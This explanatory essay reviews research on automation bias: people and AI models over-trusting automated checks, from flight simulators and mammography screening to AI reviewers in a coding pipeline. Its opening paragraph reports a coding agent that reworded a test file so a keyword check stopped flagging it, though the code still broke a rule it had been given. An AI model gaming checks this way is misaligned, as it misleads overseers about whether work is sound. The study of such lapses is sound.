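An agent can also pass a check without fixing the problem the check is meant to catch. The automatic checks search for words that often accompany invented data, and they rejected one test file because it contained the word "synthetic". The coding agent reworded the text, and the reviewer then approved the file. The tests still created their own data, although the agent in charge had earlier said that tests must never do this. The data were harmless test examples, but the rewording removed the warning without changing what the code did.

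A scientist makes the final decision on whether a new tool joins the trusted version of the toolkit. Zhou has not yet measured how much work this takes, and the experiment did not test how carefully people examine a tool that has already passed two layers of checks.

### When a model trusts another tool

The reviewer in Zhou's pipeline sees the report from the automatic checks before it reads the code. A language model in this position could over-rely on another program, much as a person might. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* by asking models to look for faults in code using notes from an analysis program. Some notes were true, and others wrongly listed a necessary safeguard as present or missing.

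The models handled false warnings fairly well, because a warning led them to look for the safeguard and find it. They were more likely to accept false assurances, and several then missed faults they would otherwise have found. A person who misses a fault after seeing a clean report makes a similar error of omission. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each of the program's claims in a separate step clearly improved results for one of the two models tested, but the other's gain was smaller and could have been chance.

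Zhou's reviewer seems to have mostly avoided this problem, since it rejected 46 of the 47 defective changes that had passed the automatic checks. But passing those checks is a vaguer assurance than the ones Liu and Gao used, which were about the faulty line of code itself.

### The gorilla in the data

A researcher could run all of these checks without looking at the data. In the experiment by Yanai and Lercher, a plot of the students' data showed a waving gorilla. Of the 19 students who had specific hypotheses to test, 14 missed it, compared with 5 of the 14 students who had none.

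Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* reanalysed these counts and found that they are about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes students more likely to miss the gorilla as they are if it makes no difference. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would now be about 86% sure of the effect, which the reanalysis describes as modest evidence.

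In *Your AI can't see gorillas*, the blogger chi-raag (2025) quotes the instructions and says that they went to 164 students, so the 33 in the comparison may not be typical. The group without hypotheses was also told to "Examine the data appropriately!", which may have prompted some of them to draw a plot. If so, the missing hypotheses were not the only reason they did better.

Other critics object to the lesson Yanai and Lercher drew. *The data-hypothesis relationship* argues that nobody can observe data without a hypothesis, and that hypotheses are the main source of discovery. Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied that they only recommend looking at rich data with an open mind, with or without testing a hypothesis.

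AI models did no better than the students at first. In February 2025, chi-raag gave the data to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the open-ended instructions. Both focused on averages and correlations and did not mention the picture. When shown the plot as an image, GPT-4o described an "artistic pattern" and Claude concluded that the data were probably artificial. Neither recognised a gorilla, but Claude's answer would have been enough to stop a researcher using the data.

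Newer models are much better at reading plots, though the tests use other data. Posit (2026), a company that makes software for data analysis, has developed two of these tests, the first of which uses counterintuitive plots. In one plot, larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones, and none of the models in an early trial by Posit described this correctly. Couch (2026) reports in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that the best score on such plots has since risen from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to about 73% for one released in June 2026.

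The second test is closer to everyday error-checking. It hides subtle signs of realistic faults, such as a stuck sensor or a bad merge, in the plots, and the best models scored only 16%. They usually caught the same kinds of fault when the signs were a little clearer, so Posit thinks the models missed the subtle signs, not that they detected them but left them out. Models did worse when they had added a fitted line to the plot without being asked. A current model would probably detect something as obvious as a gorilla if it looked at the plot.

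Plotting data seems to help AI models as well as people. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) found in *Does visualization help AI understand data?* that two models described datasets more accurately when given a scatter plot along with the numbers.

A narrow task can make a model overlook something it can see. *Beyond the Task* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model searched chest scans for nodules and mentioned an inserted gorilla in only 1 of 24 runs. Models of the same family named the gorilla every time when they reviewed that image on its own. Asking directly about the gorilla is not a good solution, because models given leading questions reported gorillas in ordinary videos almost as often as in videos that contained one. A researcher would probably do better to ask for a plain description of each plot, separately from the analysis.

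## Why people watch a reliable machine less: the flight-simulator experiments

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have used simple flight simulators to study whether having a tool makes people check less. Most of the evidence from scientific work doesn't show whether it does. In the simulator experiments, the psychologists decide when the machine will fail, so they can count how many of its failures people notice.

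### A computer that watches the gauges

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 people, in more detail. Participants did two tasks by hand, using a joystick to keep a circle in the centre of a window and switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four temperature and pressure gauges.

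The gauges went out of range 16 times in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

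| Computer's reliability | Faults it caught in each block | Faults left for the person in each block | Total left over ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 | 7 | 70 |
| Variable | 14 and 9 in turn | 2 and 7 in turn | 45 |

People whose computer varied in reliability caught about 82% of the faults it missed. People whose computer had constant reliability caught about 33%, with no significant difference between high and low reliability. Both groups had been good at spotting faults when they did the whole task by hand. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 that followed.

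In the last two blocks, the computer stopped catching faults. The people who were used to constant reliability improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others.

In the second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they caught the computer's misses very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

### An aid that also gives advice

The computer in those experiments could only cause errors of omission, because it never recommended actions. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested an aid that also recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with the aid. All the students had instruments that were always right, so those with the aid could check all its output against them.

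The aid occasionally failed to announce an event that required a response. Students with the aid responded to about 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students with only the instruments. The aid also gave some wrong advice, which students followed about 65% of the time even though the instruments contradicted it.

These percentages cover only the occasions when the aid failed, so they don't show whether it did more harm than good. Suppose students with the aid respond to every event it announces and to 59% of the rest, while students without it respond to 97% of all events. The group with the aid then misses more events in total only if the aid fails to announce more than about 7% of them (0.03 divided by 0.41). The aid's wrong advice would lower that threshold, because it causes errors that students without the aid can't make.

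### Competing tasks

The monitoring-only experiment is the best evidence that people miss failures because other tasks compete for their attention. In that experiment, people had no other tasks, and the gauges were no easier to read than before.

If people whose computer had constant reliability shifted attention from the gauges to the joystick or the fuel, they might have done better on those tasks than people whose computer varied in reliability. Their scores did not differ significantly, and Parasuraman and colleagues concluded in 1992 that the groups had divided their attention in the same way. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 24 people. A little extra attention may barely improve joystick control, and in a companion experiment the fuel scores varied greatly from person to person.

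The eye-tracking studies described earlier give more direct evidence that people shift their attention away from the machine. But Merritt and colleagues report that two research teams put the automated display in the centre of the screen and still could not eliminate complacency. Making a warning easier to see may therefore achieve little if people are thinking about something else.

### Trust and hidden failures

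People may also watch a machine less because it has worked well. In its simplest form, this explanation predicts that they will watch a poor machine more closely than a good one. The 1992 results don't fit that prediction. The low-reliability computer missed 7 of every 16 faults, but people were no better at catching its misses than those of the computer that missed only 2 of every 16.

Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that a computer's consistency matters more than its success rate. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form an opinion of something when they first meet it and stop revising that opinion if the thing keeps behaving the same way. A computer that alternates between good and bad blocks keeps giving them reasons to reconsider. This explanation fits the data well, but if the groups were of equal size, only about six people used each of the constant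 computers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of reliability. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people did catch more failures when the machine was less reliable, though still fewer than when they worked by hand.

Also, a failure can lower someone's trust only if they know about it. In the simulator, a fault that nobody noticed disappeared after ten seconds. Someone who caught a third of the low-reliability computer's misses would see it correct nine faults in a block and miss two or three. The computer would seem to catch about 80% of all faults, when it caught 56%. Researchers can overestimate a checking tool in the same way, because they don't know about the errors that both they and the tool missed.

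### Rare errors

People often miss things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Part of the effect may come from answering "no" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, though people still missed many in later experiments with harder pictures.

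The effect matters for automated checks because a good tool makes the remaining errors rarer. In an earlier example, a tool cut the share of papers with a wrong p-value from 10% to about 0.55%. A referee who checks p-values after the tool has run will therefore almost never find a wrong one, and may well become worse at spotting them.

But the rarity of faults doesn't explain why people did differently with constant and variable computers. Over ten blocks, both kinds left an average of 45 faults for each person to catch. People also did no better with the constant computer that left 70 than with the one that left 20.

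Rarity may explain more of Skitka and colleagues' results. Students without the aid had to find every event on the instruments. Those with it had to find only the few it didn't announce, so they had much less reason to expect one at any moment. The experiment can't separate the effect of trusting the aid from the effect of rarely finding anything.

### Shared responsibility

People often make less effort in a group than alone, and someone who works with a machine may treat it as another member of the group. If so, making that person personally responsible for the result should increase their effort. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a later experiment, published in 2000. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds than students accountable for neither.

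More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI system. Emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked the system's recommendations, but telling them that it could make mistakes led them to check more. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support, which seems too strong because their review covers only studies from 2015 onwards and so omits the experiment from 2000.

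Differences in responsibility can't explain the 1993 result, because everyone received the same instructions. They all knew they had to catch the failures the computer missed, but the people using a computer whose reliability stayed constant still overlooked most of them.

### One account of complacency and bias

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey combined several of these explanations into an account in which attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. A person with several tasks starts to look at the machine's work less often. If nothing bad happens, they conclude that this is safe and look even less. When the machine eventually gives wrong advice, they may not look at the evidence against it.

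They may also look at the evidence without taking it in, or see it and decide that the machine knows better. Skitka and colleagues would have counted all three as the same error of commission, because their experiment recorded what students did but not why. The remedies would differ, since someone who never opens the raw data needs a reason to open it, but that wouldn't help someone who already reads the data and dismisses it.

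Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts are affected as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also occurs in teams. (Training in which the machine fails may be more useful than ordinary practice.)

Expertise still seems to help. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Bond and colleagues in which 30 doctors read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Wrong automated diagnoses reduced the accuracy of doctors training in cardiology from 85% to 42%, and of the other doctors from 86% to 27%. A senior scientist checking a tool's results is probably less likely than a student to be misled by its errors, but can still make many mistakes.

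### When checking less makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that most experiments on complacency had not shown that people were complacent. People have limited time, so it is sensible to look less often at something that rarely goes wrong. A missed fault is not enough to show complacency, because even someone who looks as often as they should will miss a fault that appears and disappears between two looks.

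Each fault in the 1993 experiment lasted ten seconds, which strengthens this objection. If people looked at the gauges at regular intervals and always recognised a fault when they saw one, someone who looked every 30 seconds would catch a third of the faults, about as many as people caught when the computer's reliability was constant. Someone who looked every 12 seconds would catch 83%, about as many as people caught when its reliability varied. Whether one look every 30 seconds is too few depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how much each look disrupts the other tasks. The researchers reported neither, so nobody can calculate how often people should have looked.

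A similar calculation applies to research. Let *p* be the chance that an item contains an error that the tool missed, *d* the chance that a person who checks the item finds it, *L* the time lost if nobody finds it until later, and *c* the time needed for the check. Checking saves time on average if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds 60% of errors. The table gives the average time it saves.

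| Chance of an error that the tool missed | Saving if the error would cost 40 hours | Saving if it would cost 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 minutes | 12 hours |
| 0.5% | 7 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 0.05% | Under 1 minute | 7 minutes |

If an undetected error wastes 40 hours, checking is worthwhile when 5% of the items contain an error, but not when 0.5% do. A scientist who stops checking because a tool now makes a tenth as many errors could therefore be right. But if the same error would ruin a year's work or harm patients, checking would still be worthwhile.

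The formula leaves out one benefit of checking, which can also reveal that the tool has stopped working. Suppose the tool processes 100 items a week and the researcher spends 50 minutes checking five of them at random. One week the tool breaks and leaves errors in 30% of the items. If the researcher notices 60% of the errors in the items they check, each check has an 18% chance of revealing the problem, and five checks have a 63% chance. A researcher who checks nothing may not find out for months. Even a reliable tool is therefore seldom best left unchecked, though a few checks are often enough.

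Some experiments answer the objection better than others. In 1993, people whose computers varied in reliability caught far more faults than people whose computers were constant, and did not do measurably worse on the other tasks. This suggests that the people with constant computers could have looked more often without doing much worse on those tasks, though the measures may have been too crude to detect a decline. Neglecting a computer that missed seven faults every ten minutes is especially hard to justify. Skitka and colleagues' students without an aid responded to 97% of the events, so the work was manageable, but the researchers didn't measure how often anyone checked the instruments.

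Bahner, Hüper and Manzey answered Moray and Inagaki more directly in 2008. They had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis and recorded which ones participants opened. Participants generally opened too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check less than the others. This method measures checking directly, but a complete check isn't always optimal, since opening every reading takes time that could be more useful elsewhere.

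### How much the machine does

Machines also differ in how much of the task they take over. Some only display information, some analyse it, some recommend an action, and some carry the action out. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments to see how this affects people. The more a machine did, the better people and machine performed together while it worked, and the worse they performed when it failed. As the machine did more, people were also less aware of what was happening and had a lower workload, though the effect on workload was weaker.

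The harm seemed most likely when machines went from analysing information to choosing an action. In research, this is roughly the difference between a program that lists inconsistent p-values and an AI agent that corrects them in the manuscript. An author who receives the list still has to find out which number is wrong, but may never open the original output if the agent has already made the corrections. However, the meta-analysis covered machine operators rather than researchers, and because it summarised its experiments by statistical significance, it shows the direction of the effects more clearly than their size.

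### Thirty-five studies of people and AI

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments, published between 2015 and 2025, in which 19,774 people made decisions with AI or similar aids. The most common measure of automation bias was how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. Trust, task complexity and workload tended to increase the bias, while professional experience reduced it. Explanations of the AI's advice often made people trust it more without helping them notice its mistakes.

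Several of the individual results bear on automated checks in research.

- In a series of experiments on finding objects in images, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing a target that the AI had missed than a false alarm. A false alarm tells people where to look, but they have to find a missed target for themselves.
- Duan and colleagues found that people carried trust over from one AI system to another, which they seldom do with human teammates. A scientist who has had good results from one checking tool may therefore trust a new one too soon.
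- Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft with AI advice. Those with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those with the most knowledge relied on it about as much as they should.
- Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make a difficult task easier to check. This fits the cost calculation above, because people are more willing to check when it takes less effort.

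Three of the studies, on teachers' contracts, crimes and mental health, found no general automation bias. People mostly followed advice that agreed with what they already believed. In the study of teachers' contracts, for example, participants were more inclined to follow a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Similarly, a scientist who expects an effect may accept an automated check that supports it and question one that doesn't, so the amount of checking would depend more on the result than on the tool.

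Romeo and Conti's review doesn't estimate how common automation bias is. It treats complacency and automation bias as interchangeable, so it can't show how often people skipped a check and how often they checked but believed the AI anyway. They also acknowledge that their database search missed several relevant studies. They added others from reference lists and their own files, which makes the selection harder to reproduce.

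### From two hours to several months

The 1993 participants spent two hours with the computer, in four half-hour sessions. Research projects last much longer, and they differ from the experiment in several ways that affect which findings apply to them.

Scientists usually have more time to check than the people in the simulator did. A wrong number in a manuscript stays there until someone changes it, whereas a fault on a gauge disappeared after ten seconds. A scientist can also set aside an afternoon only for checking, which is closer to the experiment in which people caught most of the computer's misses. The 33% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors scientists will catch.

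The effect of competing work applies more clearly to scientists, who have experiments to run, students to supervise and deadlines to meet. An automated check makes it easier for them to put off looking at the data. They may also get less feedback than the participants did. A participant who pressed the right key saw the gauge return to normal at once, whereas a scientist may learn about an error years after publication, or never.

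The experiments provide little evidence about what happens to people's skills. In the companion experiment from 1992, people did a task by hand for ten minutes, let the computer do it for ten, and then took over again with no significant loss of performance, but ten minutes is too short a break to forget much. In another experiment, people planned flights in sessions two weeks apart. When they returned to planning by hand, those who had used only automation in the practice sessions had declined the most, and those who had practised by hand had declined the least. A scientist who has let AI write every analysis for a year could have the same difficulty, and might be unable to see what is wrong with the code even when checking it carefully.

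## Reading medical images with computer assistance

The most detailed measurements of how people work with an imperfect automated checker come from breast-cancer screening. Radiologists have used software to look for tumours in X-ray images for more than twenty years. Many of the cancers they miss later cause symptoms or show up at another examination, so researchers can count them, which is rarely possible with errors in scientific papers.

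A screening examination normally produces four images, called mammograms, two of each breast. A reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. European programmes normally have two people read each examination, and the readers can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting. In Sweden this process finds cancer in about five of every thousand women screened.

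Detection software marks areas that look suspicious. The reader decides whether each marked area could be cancer, but also has to search the rest of the image, because the software misses some tumours. Most marks are false alarms. An older program, studied in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, marked at least one area in 64% of cases, although almost three-quarters of the cases were normal. A reader who keeps dismissing false alarms may come to find an unmarked image more informative than one with several marks.

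### Cancers without a mark

In a British trial in the early 2000s, fifty readers examined 180 cases, once with marks from a program called R2 ImageChecker and once without them. The marks had no significant effect on the readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) or specificity (the share of normal cases not recalled). But the program had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how its failures affected the readers.

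*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a harder set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The program had marked the right place in only 10 of the cancer cases, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined the cases with the program's marks and recalled just 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were just difficult, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without the marks.

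| Type of case | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The difficulty of the cases was only part of the explanation. Six experienced readers reexamined the cancers, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Even without these six cancers, readers with the program recalled only 33% of the cancers it did not mark, compared with 54% for readers without it.

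The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, so the group with the program does not seem to have been less qualified. But it recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including those with correctly marked cancers. Some of the gap may therefore exist because these readers were more reluctant to recall anyone, but probably not all of it, since the gap was by far the widest for unmarked cancers.

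The readers also had good reason to trust an image without marks. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had contained only one or two unmarked cancers. This time there were nine, and the researchers hid the change. Five of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire said the marks had been more useful than before, because fewer were distracting. Alberdi and colleagues accept that relying on a missing mark may be reasonable. Moray and Inagaki made a similar argument about checking reliable machines less often. Such reliance would be more reasonable still in ordinary screening, where nearly every unmarked image is normal.

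A reader can miss an unmarked cancer by ending the search early, or by seeing something odd and deciding it must be harmless because the program did not mark it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* gives some evidence for the second explanation. In one of its experiments, people who had found a cancer were more likely to mistake it for a benign mass when the software's marks were wrong. The same laboratory has seen this in some of its other experiments but not all.

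### Wrong ratings and missing warnings

Radiologists also follow wrong advice about what an image shows. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that a new AI system would suggest a rating for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The AI did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. All the suggestions for the first ten mammograms were correct, to build confidence in the system. For the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) gives the results in a review, *Augmentation or erosion?*

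| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after bad advice. The table exaggerates the harm, however, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Good advice presumably led to some of the correct ratings in the middle column, so radiologists working alone might have scored lower than that column shows. A wrong rating is also not necessarily a missed cancer. And people may not be especially gullible about machines, because Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians did about as badly when the same wrong advice seemed to come from a human expert.

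Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since one used software from around 2000 and the other used none. But newer studies have found similar effects. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists who saw an AI's deliberately altered advice before making their own assessment followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). The figure was 18% when the AI also displayed a heatmap of the areas behind its recommendation.

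AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study that tracked where readers looked. Ten readers examined 60 cases without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. With the AI's output on the screen, their eyes settled on these images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56).

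Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, believes these eye movements explain the missed cancers. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he says that the readers' visual search contracted. That may be partly right, but changes of 4 to 6% seem small when readers missed almost half the cancers they had found before. A small average change could hide a complete failure to look at one important spot. Readers may also have looked at the tumours and dismissed them.

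The same readers did better with the AI on normal cases that it had wrongly marked, where their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The AI attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. In one normal case with scores of 10% and 35%, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did so with it. Like the readers in 2004, they had generally become less inclined to recall women. All of them read the cases without the AI first, so some of the change could also come from seeing the cases again.

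### A trial with 106,000 women

These experiments deliberately included far more software errors than would occur in a clinic, so they can't show whether computer assistance makes screening better or worse. The best evidence on that comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists.

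Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe how radiologists used AI to read mammograms in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start, but saw the marks only after turning them on at the end of their reading.

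Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results, including interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The table combines results from the two papers with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

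| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the trial, radiologists who used the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The time saved may be less than 44%, because the trial counted readings rather than hours. In the eye-tracking study, readers spent 34 seconds on cases with at least four marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

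The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The difference of 11 cases, which Lund University announced as "fewer missed cancer cases", could easily be chance. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers showed that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, which was their aim.

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those working without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards among the women they screened. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Because a computer had assigned the women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of tumours. Most of the 65 extra cancers therefore presumably have counterparts in the group screened without AI that were still undiagnosed after two years. Some of those will turn up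 at later examinations, and some might never cause any harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless. But the trial did not measure how many women received unnecessary treatment, or whether fewer died.

The AI flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They used their own judgment and recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all of them would have produced considerably more false alarms.

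Other ways of using AI have produced smaller gains. Hernström and colleagues mention two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which detection was only 4 to 5% higher with one reader using AI than with two readers without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* lists two other studies, neither randomised, with increases of 17% and 18%. Older software did worse. American clinics adopted it widely and insurers paid for it, but according to Pesapane, studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the expected benefit.

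### More cancers found, and more of some kinds missed

Software can help readers find more cancers overall, even if they overlook more of the ones the software misses, because it also detects cancers that people overlook. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of the AI used in MASAI on past examinations. The AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that readers had found at screening and to 45.0% of the interval cancers.

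If the same percentages applied to the 355 cancers in the MASAI group without AI, the AI would give its top score to 228 of the 262 cancers that radiologists found and to 42 of the 93 interval cancers. The other 34 cancers that radiologists found would get a lower score, so only one radiologist would read those scans. If that radiologist overlooked 45% of these cancers, the proportional fall in the eye-tracking study, the clinic would miss about 15 cancers that it used to find. But it would still find more cancers overall if the AI's scores and marks helped radiologists find at least 16 of the 42 interval cancers.

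The loss would probably be smaller than this, because the AI also marks areas in examinations that score 8 or 9. The gain is uncertain, since a high score doesn't guarantee that the radiologist will recognise the tumour. The net effect depends mostly on how often the software is right. In the eye-tracking study, the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so readers' sensitivity on the other 26 would have had to rise by about 17 percentage points to offset the 32-point fall on the 14 it missed. If the software missed only one cancer in ten, a rise of less than four points would be enough.

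The gains and losses from computer assistance may come from the same change in behaviour. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. This is efficient if the software has marked the right areas, but it leaves less time to find a tumour anywhere else.

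The MASAI researchers used this kind of influence on purpose. They showed radiologists the risk scores to create a "beneficial bias". They wanted radiologists to be less suspicious of low-risk examinations, to avoid false alarms, and more suspicious of high-risk ones, to avoid misses. Checking low-risk images less closely is not complacency in the sense defined earlier if the scores justify it, and in MASAI the scores seem to have justified it on average.

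It is still unknown whether radiologists in the trial overlooked more of the cancers that the AI missed. The researchers did not run the AI on the mammograms of women screened without it, so they couldn't compare cancers with low AI scores in the two groups. They could still run it on the stored images, but the comparison would not isolate the effect of over-reliance, because low-scoring examinations in the AI group also had one reader instead of two.

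One possible sign of such a loss is that radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those without it found 40. This was the only common type of cancer that radiologists found less often with AI. Hernström and colleagues consider whether the AI gives these tumours low scores, but cite an earlier study that does not support the idea. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

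### Working without the AI again

Doctors who get used to AI might also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors are judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which software that highlights possible adenomas on the screen raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

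In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors detect polyps during colonoscopy. They compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

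The main objection is that the two periods may have differed in other ways. Different patients came in different months, and nobody assigned doctors or centres to AI at random. If doctors preferred to use the AI on patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the remaining patients would fall even if the doctors had lost no skill. The fall persisted after statistical adjustment, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded. A comparison group of similar centres that had not yet introduced AI would have made the evidence much stronger.

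Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become less attentive after getting used to the machine's prompts, which they could probably correct more easily than a loss of skill. Sánchez calls the result an early signal and says it doesn't show a lasting effect.

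A fall of 6 points would matter most to clinics that use AI only some of the time. Suppose AI adds 9 points to the detection rate when it is on, as in the less favourable of the two trials, and getting used to it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. A clinic that used AI in less than 40% of its examinations would then find adenomas in fewer patients overall than if it had never used AI. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different countries and kinds of study. It also assumes that doctors' own detection doesn't get worse while the AI is on.

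No follow-up has yet settled whether doctors get worse at working without AI. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that measured this directly. One person did the search and did not try to make it exhaustive, so it may have missed relevant studies.

### Clinicians who check what AI writes

Clinicians now also use AI to write documents, and researchers have asked them directly how much they check what it writes. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Fifty-six of them used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, at least once a week for documents such as discharge summaries and referral letters.

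These 56 people said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's documents line by line before adding them to a patient's record. Thirty-six had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if left in. Those who trusted the AI more tended to check less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31).

People who had found a serious error reported checking 74.1% of documents, while the others reported checking 63.5%. Finding an error may make people more careful, but people who check more also have more chances to find one. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also relies on respondents' own estimates, and they may not like to admit how little they check.

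Checking 70% of documents line by line isn't necessarily complacent. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that experienced users may concentrate on the documents and passages where they expect errors and skim the rest. The survey did not cover how many errors the skipped documents contained or which documents they were, which matters because skimming a list of drug doses is very different from skimming a translated information leaflet.

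How people check matters as well as how often. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a comparison of 100 discharge summaries in which AI-written summaries contained more errors than physician-written ones, mainly because the AI left things out. A summary that omits a diagnosis can still read well, so someone who reads every line may miss the omission. Comparing the summary with the patient's notes gives them a good chance of finding it.

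### Differences from research

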